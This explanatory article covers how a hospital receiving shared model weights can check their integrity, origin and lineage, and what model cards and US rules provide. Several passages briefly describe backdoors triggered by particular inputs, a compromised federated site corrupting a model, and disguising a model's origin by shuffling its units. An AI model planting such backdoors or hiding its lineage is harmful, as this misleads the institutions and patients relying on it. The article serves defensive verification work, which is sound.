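# Verifying AI model weights received from another institution, and who is liable for the harm they cause

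## What changes hands when an institution shares a trained model

A machine-learning model is a computer program that gets its behavior from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. During training, software runs the program on examples, compares each output with the desired one, and adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, to reduce the difference. The program's architecture specifies the arithmetic it does with the weights. The weights and architecture together determine the model's outputs, so an institution that has both can run the model on its own machines without help from whoever trained it.

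Hospitals, universities, companies and public bodies now share trained models, often because they cannot share the data. The recipient gets a file of numbers that a person cannot interpret by reading, along with claims about who trained the model, on which records, how well it performs and what it is fit for. This raises the questions of how much the recipient can check and who is liable when a claim proves false and somebody is hurt. Most of the detailed answers come from medicine, where the rules on sharing models between institutions are most developed.

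### The files and their ancestry

Engineers call a saved file of weights a checkpoint, because it records the weights at one moment of training. In *Clinical-T5*, Lehman and Johnson (2023) released four language models they had trained on notes from MIMIC, a research database of records from a Boston hospital. Their package is typical. It contains the weights, a configuration file that describes the model, and a few small files for converting words into the numbers the model works on, but not the notes themselves. Three of the models have about 220 million weights each, and the fourth has 770 million.

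Institutions usually start from a base model, a general model that someone else has trained, and train it further on narrower data, which is called fine-tuning. One of Lehman and Johnson's four models began as T5-Base, a general language model from Google. Another group trained T5-Base further on biomedical abstracts and articles to make SciFive. Lehman and Johnson then trained SciFive for ten more passes through the hospital notes. An institution that receives this checkpoint gets a single file that three groups have trained, each on a different body of text.

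A method that takes less computation leaves the base model's weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter. The sender can share the adapter alone, and a recipient who already has the right base model attaches it. With the wrong base, the adapter is useless or harmful, so the claim about which base it belongs to matters even more than usual.

Long chains of adaptation are common. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that on Hugging Face, the largest public platform for sharing models, fine-tuned models drew 21% of downloads, and models whose original, general training had been continued drew another 16%. Models with two or more rounds of adaptation drew 7%. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced family trees across 1.86 million models and found that model cards, the documents in which makers describe their models, get shorter with each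 generation and rely more on templates and automatically generated text. A recipient at the end of a long chain therefore tends to get less information about a model that has more history to explain.

### Why send a model instead of the data

Chang, Balachandar and colleagues made an early argument for passing models between hospitals in *Institutionally Distributed Deep Learning Networks* (2017). A single hospital often has too few patients to train a good model, especially for a rare disease. Pooling records would solve this, but medical images take up a lot of storage, law or ethics may forbid sharing them, and hospitals may prefer to keep data they know are valuable. Hospitals can instead send each other the model, which is small compared with the images.

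Chang and colleagues tested how much accuracy is lost when hospitals share a model instead of their images. They divided retinal photographs from 6,000 patients among four simulated hospitals and trained models to tell healthy eyes from eyes damaged by diabetes. Models trained at a single hospital averaged 56.3% accuracy on new patients, and averaging the outputs of all four raised that only to 60.0%. Sending one model to each hospital in turn, with one long stretch of training at each, gave 68.1%. Sending it around repeatedly, with one pass through the local images per visit, gave 77.3%, close to the 78.7% of a model trained on all the images in one place.

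The result was encouraging, but the test was easier than real use would be. All four "hospitals" were random samples from one collection, so their patients and record-keeping did not differ as those of real hospitals do. The paper also assumed that a model "does not contain any individually-identifiable patient information". But language models can memorize and leak their training data, which is why Lehman and Johnson restricted access to their weights six years later.

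Institutions have since moved from simulated transfers to real ones. *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model* (Guo, Fries and colleagues, 2024) tested a Stanford model on records from a children's hospital in Toronto and an adult hospital in Boston. Stanford researchers had trained the model, which has 141 million weights, on the coded records of 2.57 million patients. The study scored models on eight predictions, such as death in hospital or readmission within 30 days, using a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In Toronto, a conventional model trained on local records averaged 0.855. The Stanford model averaged 0.880 without further training, a difference that could have been due to chance, and 0.901 after further training on Toronto records, a significant gain. The hospitals also needed 60 to 90% less patient data than training a comparable model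 from scratch would have required. Anyone who meets the conditions can download the weights trained on Stanford's records, but Toronto could not publish its dataset because of the risk to patients' privacy.

Institutions now share models across continents too. Nicora, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-continental generalizability of EHR foundation model*, ran the same Stanford model on admissions to a hospital in Pavia, Italy, to predict how long patients would stay. They first had to translate Italian codes into the 26,249 codes the model recognizes, and succeeded for 98% of diagnosis codes but only 36% of drug codes. The predictions were good across all departments, but counting the codes in each patient's record worked slightly better than the borrowed model within rehabilitation and oncology. A model can therefore arrive intact and still be unable to use much of what the recipient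 has recorded about its patients' medicines.

Figures for how often hospitals transfer models to each other are hard to find, and the available ones measure related things. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, counted about 2.67 million public model repositories on Hugging Face on February 28, 2026. Most attract little notice, since only 66,909 of the 967,002 that were at least six months old and of substantial size had two or more likes. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analyzed a national survey in which 81% of US hospitals used some form of AI in 2025 and 34% used it to write discharge summaries. Of the hospitals with generative AI, 85% had tools from an outside developer, 61% had tools from the vendor of their record system, and 29% had developed their own, which Richwine and colleagues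 think mostly means adjusting a commercial product. These categories show who made a tool but not who holds its weights. I think buying from a vendor is far more common than receiving weights from another hospital, but the survey does not establish this.

### The routes a model can take

The simplest route is open release, in which the maker posts the weights for anyone to download. BioMistral-7B, a medical language model, is available this way under a permissive license. Many other "open" medical models come with more conditions. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) used 22 downloadable models. Meditron, Med42 and other medical models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma required accepting custom licenses, and several required an access request. A hospital that adapts one of these base models also takes on its license terms.

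With gated release, the maker posts the weights but decides who gets them. In its *Model Card for UNI*, Harvard's Mahmood Lab offers a model with 681 million weights that it trained on pathology slides from the hospital group Mass General Brigham. Applicants need an institutional email address and must promise to use the model only for non-commercial academic research, not to pass on copies, and not to try to re-identify patients. Colleagues of an approved user must register separately. For Stanford Shah Lab's *gpt-base-2048-clmbr*, which was trained on Stanford records, applicants must show a certificate of training in research ethics, and the lab prohibits any use in real decisions about patients. These gates control who downloads the file, but the limits on how it is used and shared afterwards depend on recipients keeping their promises.

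Two institutions can also share a model directly, under a contract. The company Bioptimus uses both methods for one pathology model. Academics can request the weights on Hugging Face, while commercial users arrange their own deployment with the company or through a cloud provider. Unlike someone who clicks "accept" on a download page, a recipient who negotiates a contract can ask for test results, warranties or a say in what happens when something goes wrong.

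A fourth route starts inside a secure research environment, a computing facility where researchers analyze sensitive records and staff check the results before releasing them. Those results used to be mostly tables and graphs. A trained model is harder to check because under some conditions an outsider can reconstruct training data from it, as *Machine learning models, trusted research environments and UK health data* (2023) explains. Facilities have different policies on models. UK LLC, which holds data from long-running British population studies, lets no AI model in or out, whereas Eastern England SDE (2026) has researchers assess a model's privacy risks before export.

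In federated learning, several sites train one model together without moving their records. A coordinating server sends every site the current weights. Each site trains the model on its own records and sends back the changes to the weights. The server combines these changes into a new version, and the cycle repeats. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) gives examples of the method's use, including predicting the course of COVID-19 and outlining brain tumors on scans. The design resembles the circulating model of Chang and colleagues, except that all the sites train at once.

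Keeping patient records at each institution does not remove the risk. In *A Pragmatic Framework for Federated Learning Risk and Governance*, Bottomly, Barnes and colleagues (2026) point out that the model updates sites exchange can leak information about patients, and that one compromised site can corrupt the model for all of them. They also find that partner institutions lack a shared agreement on who makes decisions and who is accountable for the result. A model with a dozen contributors also has no single sender to contact when something goes wrong.

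Federated learning is also rarer in practice than its literature suggests. Santos and Keane (2026), in *Federated Learning Authenticity Standard for Healthcare*, cite a review in which only 5.2% of health studies involved real clinical application. *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics* (2026) reports clinical deployment in 13% of the studies it reviewed. The two reviews cover different sets of studies, but in both, most of the work is simulation, often with one dataset cut into pieces. Santos and Keane want authors to declare where their study falls on a scale from 0 to 5, where real federation between institutions begins at level 3. The retina experiment of 2017 would be at level 1. The technique may still suit hospitals with few records. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) suggests that such hospitals begin with a federated model and shift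 towards local training as their own data accumulate.

A recipient that has the weights, however it got them, has white-box access. It can read every number, compare the file with other models, run as many tests as its resources allow, and train the model further. A customer that reaches a model only through a vendor's service has black-box access, so it can only send inputs and see outputs, within the vendor's limits. White-box access is better for checking a model but worse for the people in its training data, because anyone who has downloadable weights can probe, modify and redistribute the model outside the sender's control, as Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2026) argue in *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models*.

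### Hospital A and hospital B

In a hypothetical case, hospital A fine-tunes an open language model on its own clinical notes and sends the weights to hospital B. B fine-tunes the model again and uses it to draft patient summaries. One summary omits an allergy, and a patient of B is injured. Separately, a patient of A finds her diagnosis in one of the model's outputs.

Both events can happen without anyone intending harm. *Comorbidity Classification from Clinical Free-Text using Large Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers at a hospital center in Bern fine-tuned an open model from the French company Mistral to identify patients' other illnesses from free text. The model scored 0.92 out of 1 on Bern's records and 0.88 on discharge summaries from the Boston database. Bern's doctors often list such illnesses together in a section on risk factors, and the researchers suspect the model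 learned to rely on this habit. A model could miss an allergy for the same reason if A's doctors record allergies in a different place from B's. For the diagnosis, Tonekaboni and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical, in which a clinician accepts an autocomplete suggestion that puts a stranger's name and phone number into a patient's chart.

B knows none of this when the file arrives. It wants to know whether the file is the one A sent and whether the model descends from the base model A named. It also wants to know what the model retains of the notes A trained it on, and what the model might do. The model could make ordinary mistakes on unfamiliar records or, less likely, contain a backdoor, which is behavior that somebody planted to appear only when a particular input is present.

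Verifying a claim, having assurance of it, and being liable if it is false are different things, though people often confuse them. Suppose A tells B that it removed every patient's name from the notes before training. B cannot verify this because it never sees the notes. It can get some assurance, for instance from an outside auditor who examined them, or from its own failed attempts to make the model produce names. This evidence may justify B's confidence, but it doesn't prove the claim. Contracts, regulators and courts determine who is liable, and their answer need not depend on how carefully B checked. Even if A did remove every name, a rare diagnosis together with a date and a treatment may still identify a patient.

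## Checking where the weights came from

Hospital B needs to know three things about the file it received: whether the bytes are the ones hospital A released (integrity), who released them (origin), and which earlier model the weights descend from (lineage). Cryptography can establish integrity almost completely and origin fairly well, with little effort. It cannot establish lineage, because signing a statement about the parent model does not make the statement true.

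### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, which is 64 characters for the common SHA-256 function. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single weight gives a different one. Nobody has published a practical way to build a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. If A reads its hash to B over the telephone and B computes the same hash from its own copy, B's file is identical to A's. Copying the hash from the web page that hosts the file is a much weaker check, since an intruder who replaced the file could replace the hash too.

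A digital signature removes the need for the telephone call. A keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. A's software uses the private key to sign the hash, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed that hash. B still needs a reason to believe that the public key is A's.

Most models consist of several files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way to sign them together, developed under the Open Source Security Foundation. The sender's software hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The signature is a separate file, so signing does not change the model. To verify the model, B's software checks the signature, hashes each file on B's disk and compares the results with the manifest. Verification fails if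 even one hash differs. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), advises recipients to verify a model right after downloading it and again just before loading it.

Private keys can leak, and a thief can then sign anything. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a way to avoid long-lived keys. A's training software proves its identity to a certificate authority, which issues a certificate valid just long enough to sign one model. The software records the signature and certificate in a transparency log. A can watch the log for models that an insider has released in its name, but the log does not prevent such a release. B can still verify the signature and the signer's identity long after the certificate expires.

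Signing used to be very rare. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in only 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face repositories, or 0.21%. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reported that even those were hard for outsiders to check, because Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys. Some large publishers have since started signing their models. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalog since March 2025, according to CoSAI. Recipients have been slower to start checking signatures, and *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) still describes checking them on download as a manual job. The standard tools are free and sign a model with one command, so B can reasonably ask A for a signature.

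### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that A made a claim and that nobody has changed it since. The claim may concern the file's hash, how A made the model, or a property such as a test score. It may still be false because A made a mistake, such as a researcher picking the wrong checkpoint from a shared folder, because A lied, or because an intruder altered the weights before A signed them. To leave less time for tampering, CoSAI recommends signing as soon as training ends and again at publication. CoSAI's remedy for a false claim is for recipients to trust that signer less, which does little to help a patient who has already been hurt.

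CoSAI also writes, wrongly, that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability in case of failures". A signature can help A show that someone altered the file after it left A's hands, but if the defect was there from the start, the signature is good evidence that the defective file was A's.

B may also end up running a file that A never signed. To fit a model onto a smaller machine, engineers often quantize it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. The result is a new file that A's signature does not cover. A third party that quantizes the model can sign its own version, but *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that this signature would be just as valid on a version the third party had tampered with. A better check is to repeat the quantization from the signed weights and compare hashes. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most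 downloaded repositories of quantized models, and none recorded everything needed to do this.

The main obstacle to recreating quantized files seems to be poor record-keeping. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate the files in four repositories that disclosed more than most. Using only the disclosed information, they reproduced none of the 4-bit files in a popular format. When they added two missing details, a compiler setting and the exact recipe for each part of the model, seven of eight files matched the originals bit for bit. B can avoid the problem by verifying A's full-size weights and quantizing them itself.

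### How often the parent is unknown

Full fine-tuning changes the weights, so the file B receives no longer matches the base model's hash. B then starts from A's claim about which base model was used. If A sends an adapter, the base model is unchanged, and B can download it from its original maker and check that maker's signature.

Public platforms usually lack information about where a model's weights came from. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) wrote in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* that over 60% of models on Hugging Face have no documentation at all, and that fewer than 30% name a parent model. The 60% figure is often misquoted as the share of models that don't document their parentage. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TensorDex*, analyzed all 2,751,212 model repositories on the platform in March 2026 and found that 74.2% lacked usable information about the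 base model, as did 54.3% of the most downloaded fifth. By their count, 99.6% of models are fine-tuned from others, so a blank field rarely means that a model has no parent.

A completed field may be wrong too. Lan and colleagues note that users often copy it from other repositories. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) found, in a manual reading of 500 model cards, that many named the original ancestor but left out the models in between. The study estimated that fewer than half of the cards with any useful information about ancestry named the direct parent. A hospital that shares a model under contract may keep better records, but it probably got its base model from the platform where these problems occur.

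### Comparing weights

A model's weights contain evidence of whether it was derived from another model. Training from scratch starts with random numbers, so two models trained independently end up with unrelated weights even if they share a design. Fine-tuning starts from an existing model's weights and usually changes them only a little. Anyone who has both models' weights can compare them to look for this similarity.

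Users made such a comparison between Reflection-70B, a model promoted in September 2024 as a breakthrough in fine-tuning, and other models, and found that the claims made for it did not hold up (Bin Adil and Aamir, *modelDNA*, 2026). They did not need the maker's cooperation, because the maker had released the weights. But the check depended on volunteers with the right skills and enough time. Bin Adil and Aamir built modelDNA to make such checks routine.

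A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 15 gigabytes, of which modelDNA reads 100 to 300 megabytes. From each large matrix of weights it takes 32 blocks of 16,384 weights, about half a million in all. It chooses the positions from the matrix's role, layer and size, so it reads the same positions in any two models of the same shape. It then makes four comparisons:

- The cosine similarity of the sampled weights, a·b / (|a||b|), is near 1 when two sets of weights point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated. A 4-bit copy of the model Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.
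- The spread of the weights varies from layer to layer, and related models tend to share the pattern.
- Small vectors of scaling factors and offsets often survive heavy further training.
- Singular values describe how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. They stay the same if someone reorders or rotates the matrix to disguise it.

modelDNA converts the results into a probability of descent, using a formula fitted to pairs of models whose ancestry is known. If it can't make a comparison, it substitutes the average result for unrelated models, so missing evidence never counts as a match. It reports descent when the probability is at least 0.90 and treats a probability between 0.50 and 0.90 as suggestive but unresolved.

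Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on real models whose parentage their makers had documented. It picked the correct parent for all 13 models in the scored test and made no false match in 107 comparisons with wrong parents. The lowest score for a true parent was 0.94 and the highest for a wrong one was 0.66. This is a good result, but the test was small. Even with no errors in 107 comparisons, the true rate of false matches could be nearly 3%, and it could be higher because the same few models appear in many of the comparisons. The tool can also miss a real parent. It found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers had expanded an existing model from 32 layers to 48.

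Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst possible failure, worse than missing a real descendant, because they expect people to use the results in public disputes. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of a Huawei model and an Alibaba model. Unrelated pairs typically score 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied copying, the group's analysis disappeared from the web, and no neutral party could rerun it. modelDNA therefore shows the scores of unrelated models beside each result and labels the weights "statistically consistent" with descent. Hospital B, however, should follow up on scores well below the level that would justify an accusation, because asking A an unnecessary question does little harm, while missing a wrong parent could do a lot.

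Some models have several parents, because their makers merged existing models by combining their weights. If y stands for the sampled weights of the merged model and x₁, x₂ and so on for those of its parents, then

y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …, where the shares α add up to 1.

The shares are hard to find directly, because the parents usually descend from one base and are nearly identical. modelDNA gets around this by subtracting the base, x₀:

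y − x₀ ≈ α₁(x₁ − x₀) + α₂(x₂ − x₀) + …

This leaves the change that each parent's fine-tuning made. These changes usually point in very different directions, so ordinary least squares can separate them. For the merged model Monarch-7B, the method estimated the parents' shares as 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, close to the published 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. modelDNA still labeled the result ambiguous, because two of the parents had changed in almost the same way and the merging method had added noise.

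Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can shuffle its internal units without changing its outputs, so comparing weights directly no longer works. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) designed a score that still works after shuffling. Most modern language models consist of residual blocks, each of which adds a correction to its input. They multiply a block's output matrix by its input matrix to get M = W_out W_in. Shuffling the units with a permutation P turns this into W_out PᵀP W_in, which equals M because PᵀP is the identity.

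They then split the product into two parts:

M = (tr(M)/d) I + E

Here d is the width of the model, I is the identity matrix and tr(M) is the sum of M's diagonal. Training produces a sizable identity part even in unrelated models, so sharing one is not evidence that two models are related. The remainder E is specific to a model and its relatives. The lineage score is the average cosine similarity of the remainders across matching blocks, and two models count as related if they score higher than any pair known to be independent.

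Two fine-tuned descendants of Llama-2-7B scored above 0.99 when compared with it. CodeLlama, a descendant with much more additional training, scored 0.336. Seven independently trained models scored 0.0004 or less. The method needs two models of the same depth and width, and it cannot detect distillation, in which a new model is trained to imitate another's outputs without inheriting its weights. The score is the same whichever model is compared with the other, so it shows that two models are related but not which came first, or whether both descend from a third.

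### Comparing behavior

B can also compare how models behave, which is useful when it can access the supposed parent only through a vendor's service. Similar behavior is weaker evidence, because models trained on similar data become similar. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, measured how similarly seven unrelated models represent the same text internally. Every pair scored between 0.61 and 0.80, although an earlier method treats only scores below 0.5 as a sign that models are unrelated.

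Shared mistakes are better evidence that two models are related than shared correct answers. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, look for multiple-choice questions that the source model consistently gets wrong in a way an unrelated model does not. They put 40 of these questions to the suspect model. Across 770 pairs of models, the test detected 87.8% of related pairs while wrongly flagging 1% of unrelated ones. The best of four earlier methods detected 19.4% at the same error rate. Zhang and colleagues still warn against using their test as the only basis for an accusation.

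Most of these tests have no mathematical limit on their errors. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method with such a limit. It gives the suspect model and a list of candidate ancestors the same prompts and measures how much each candidate's answers differ from the suspect's. It then tests whether the closest candidate is closer than chance would explain if all the candidates were equally distant. If so, it adds that candidate to the set of likely ancestors and repeats the test on the rest, stopping when no remaining candidate passes.

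With the usual settings, the set should contain every true ancestor on the list at least 95% of the time, provided the number of prompts is large. In a test with two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the set contained both 96% of the time and held 2.1 models on average. The 95% guarantee limits missed ancestors, whereas Bin Adil and Aamir worry more about false matches. To show that the method also keeps out unrelated models, Qiu and colleagues have to assume that every true ancestor behaves more like the suspect than any unrelated model does. The guarantee does not cover ancestors missing from the list. The method handled long lists better than methods that test one candidate at a time, which produced more false parents as the list grew.

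### A signed model with the wrong base

Suppose A's signed model card lists T5-Base as the base model, but A's researcher started from Clinical-T5, a restricted-access model made by further training T5-Base on Boston hospital notes. The hashes still match and the signature is still valid, because A did release this file and this card.

A weight comparison with T5-Base may well be positive because T5-Base is the model's grandparent, so the card would look right even though it names the wrong parent. The comparison would probably reveal the error if A had named a model from an unrelated family. Naming a distant ancestor instead of the parent is a common error. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats presenting a grandparent as a parent as a form of attack, but A could do this by accident.

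To catch the error, B must think to test Clinical-T5 as well and get access to it. An experiment by Bin Adil and Aamir shows how much the list of candidates matters. When the list included the true parent of AlphaMonarch-7B, modelDNA gave that parent a share of 1.000 and the decoys almost nothing. When the list held only more distant ancestors, it gave one grandparent a share of 0.44, which does not describe how anyone made the model. B should therefore test the named base together with its best-known medical descendants.

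Because of the wrong name, B checked the license of T5-Base instead of Clinical-T5. The conditions on Clinical-T5 may also apply to models made from it, and A cannot waive conditions that someone else set. Even with the right name, B may not find the terms in the model's repository. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found no license file in 93.4% of the 6,664 models it examined.

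B would also miss warnings about the real parent. A model can inherit biases and security flaws from its ancestors, so a hospital that knows a model's ancestry can act when somebody reports a problem with an ancestor. If researchers found a backdoor in Clinical-T5, B would have no reason to think the report concerned its own model.

The descendant also inherits whatever its ancestors retained of their training data, as Horwitz and colleagues point out. B might test the model for leaks about A's patients without thinking to test for leaks about patients from Boston. Even knowing the ancestor's correct name would not always tell B what data it was trained on, since only 7.1% of the 1.92 million models surveyed in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* have declared training datasets. If A's signature covers the model card as well as the weights, B at least has strong evidence that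 A named T5-Base, which could matter in a later dispute over who should pay.

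## What a model card tells the recipient

Hospital A's signature shows that A released the model card along with the weights, but Hospital B still has to decide how much of the card to believe. B can test some entries on its own patients, but it would need A's training data to test others, and some can't be tested at all. B also needs a card with useful entries, and in the US, whether it gets them will soon depend more on whether it asks.

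### From research proposal to nutrition label

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed that makers publish a short document, called a model card, with each model. The card should cover the model's intended use, training and evaluation data, results and limits. It should also give results for separate groups of people, because a good average can hide poor performance for some of them. One of the paper's two sample cards described a model that detects smiles in photographs, with separate error rates by age and gender.

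Medicine soon had its own version of the model card. In *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users with model facts labels* (2020), Sendak, Gao and colleagues described a one-page label for a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They wrote it for the clinicians who would see the model's warnings.

An industry group, the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), followed with a draft card in late 2024. CHAI's *Who we are* lists nearly 3,000 member organizations, 75% of them from industry. CHAI's *Applied Model Card Template* has fields for three groups of metrics, on usefulness, fairness and safety. For each group, the maker enters a goal, a result and an interpretation, and describes the type of test, the test data and the validation process. The imaging company Aidoc completed the first card, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI nutrition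 label is now open source*. Use of the card is voluntary. In 2026, makers can fill it in online, and buyers can read completed cards in CHAI's registry.

CHAI's *Applied Model Card* describes an AI product in a particular medical use, as part of a system that includes the technical infrastructure and the staff who work with it, but Hospital B receives only the weights. If A's doctors correct the model's drafts before anyone relies on them, a good safety result on A's card may be due as much to their corrections as to the model.

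### A federal requirement that ends in December 2026

The federal Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programs, and 96% of them had it in 2021, according to the Federal Register (2025). In January 2024 ONC issued a rule, HTI-1, that added a kind of compulsory model card to the program.

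The rule covered "predictive decision support interventions". Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes the definition, which covers any technology that learns relationships from training data and uses them to support decisions with a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. Developers who chose to offer such tools had to manage the tools' risks and give users a set of facts called source attributes, in plain language. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists many of these, including who developed and paid for the tool, its intended and out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of the training and test data. Developers had to provide all 31 attributes from January 2025, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026).

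In December 2025, ONC proposed removing 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria and revising another to drop the model card requirement entirely. The final rule, HTI-5, came out on October 26, 2026. It removed only 14 criteria but still dropped the source attributes and the risk-management duty (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). Both requirements end on December 28, 2026.

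ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters replied that the real readers were the hospital teams that buy, govern and check the tools. I find this convincing, because Hospital B needs to know what data a model was trained on when it decides whether to install it, while a doctor on a night shift has little use for that information. FDA review also only partly replaces the cards, since many decision-support tools inside record systems fall outside its review of medical devices.

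Even at its strongest, the rule would not have helped B much, because it applied to developers of certified record software and the tools they supplied with it, not to a hospital that sent weights to another hospital. The 31 attributes are still a useful list of questions. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write them into purchase agreements and to ask for them again with every model update. B could do the same in its agreement with A, where the answers might also serve as warranties.

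### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a program's components. If somebody finds a flaw in a component, a hospital can search its lists for every program that contains that component. Two widely used formats now cover AI models. CycloneDX added machine-learning models in 2023, with fields for the contents of a model card, and SPDX added profiles for AI and datasets in 2024. SPDX has a field for whether sensitive personal information was used in training, which the maker can answer with yes, no or "no assertion".

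If A had correctly named Clinical-T5 as the model's parent in a bill of materials, B's software could have matched the model to later warnings about Clinical-T5 even if no one remembered the connection.

Both formats are voluntary standards. US law requires makers of internet-connected medical devices to give the FDA a bill of materials when they apply for approval, but this requirement covers software components, not the data used to train a model.

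### Which claims hospital B can test

B can test accuracy on its own patients without A's help. It needs records with known correct answers and enough staff time to compare them with the model's output. It can also measure the model's speed, try it on notes in another language, and see how it performs for different groups of patients. These tests show how well the model works at B, but not whether A's figures were accurate at A.

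Other claims are about the training data. A states that the notes came from 40,000 adults, 52% of them women, and that it kept its test patients out of the training data. B would need the notes to check either claim, just as it would to check A's claim to have removed every name. If some patients were in both sets, the model may have scored well partly because it had memorized their notes, which would make A's accuracy figure too high.

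Even if A handed over all the training data it listed, some claims would remain unverified, including that A used no other data. An auditor can confirm that the listed notes exist and match their description, but cannot tell from them whether a researcher also trained the model on something else. Retraining the model from the listed notes and getting identical weights would be strong evidence, but this requires a complete record of the software, settings and random choices, which few senders keep. A later section covers cryptographic ways to support such claims.

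The intended-use entry records A's decision about what the model is for, which B cannot verify by testing the model. If the card limits the model to drafting summaries that a doctor will review, B can test only how well the model does that. The entry still matters because B takes a greater risk if it uses the model for something A warned against.

### How many patients a local test needs

Suppose A's card gives a sensitivity of 92% for drug allergies, meaning that when a patient's notes mention an allergy, the model includes it in the summary 92% of the time. B's doctors write their notes differently, and B wants to know if sensitivity has fallen to 85% or below. At 92%, the model would omit the allergies of 8 in every 100 patients whose notes mention one. At 85% it would omit 15, nearly twice as many.

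B must decide how often it will tolerate a false alarm and how often it wants to catch a real fall. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a fall to 85%, the standard formula gives

n ≈ [(1.645 × √(0.92 × 0.08) + 0.84 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / (0.92 − 0.85)]² ≈ 114

The 1.645 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The formula slightly underestimates how many patients B needs because it treats the number of omissions as continuous. An exact calculation gives about 125. B would then raise the alarm if the model omitted the allergies of 16 or more patients. If sensitivity were still 92%, B would expect 10 omissions and have a 4% chance of a false alarm. If it had fallen to 85%, B would expect about 19 omissions and have a 79% chance of detecting the drop.

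All 125 patients must have an allergy in their notes. If one patient in ten does, B's staff must read about 1,250 patients' notes to find them. Starting from the hospital's coded allergy list would save time, but it would leave out patients whose allergies appear only in the free text, and the model may do worse on those patients. B also needs about 125 patients from each group it wants to check separately, such as children or people whose notes are in a second language.

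The calculation treats A's 92% as exact. If A tested only 100 patients and the model got 92 right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 85% to 96%, so the model's true accuracy at A may have been only 85%. To compare two measured figures while keeping the same error rates, each hospital would need to test about 256 patients. A percentage on a model card is therefore much less useful without the number of patients tested.

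A clear fall would tell B not to rely on the model yet, but not why it fell. A may have tested the model on patients it had trained on, or B's doctors may record allergies in a place the model learned to ignore. A good result has limits too:

- A test of sensitivity does not count allergies the model invents. A model that listed a penicillin allergy for every patient would catch every real one, so B must also test patients without allergies.
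- Rare failures will probably not show up. If the model makes a dangerous error in one patient in 1,000, a test of 125 patients has only a 12% chance of including even one case.
- A backdoor will stay hidden unless one of the test records happens to contain its trigger.
- The result applies only to the version tested. B plans to fine-tune the model, so it has to test again afterwards, and A's card will no longer describe the model B uses.

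### How complete and accurate cards are

Most cards leave out much of what B would want to know. In *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) found that makers on Hugging Face usually filled in the section on training but were much less likely to complete the sections on evaluation and limitations. A hospital would most need those two sections before using a model on patients.

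Medical products are not clearly better documented. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored the public summaries of 1,012 devices on 17 points and found an average of 3.3. More than half gave no measure of performance. These summaries are not model cards, and makers may tell customers more than they tell the public, but the documents customers receive also have gaps. *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models From a Single Vendor* (Lu, Callahan and colleagues, 2022) compared the documentation for 12 models from Epic, a large supplier of health record systems, with 15 published reporting guidelines. The median model's documentation covered 39% of the items that applied.

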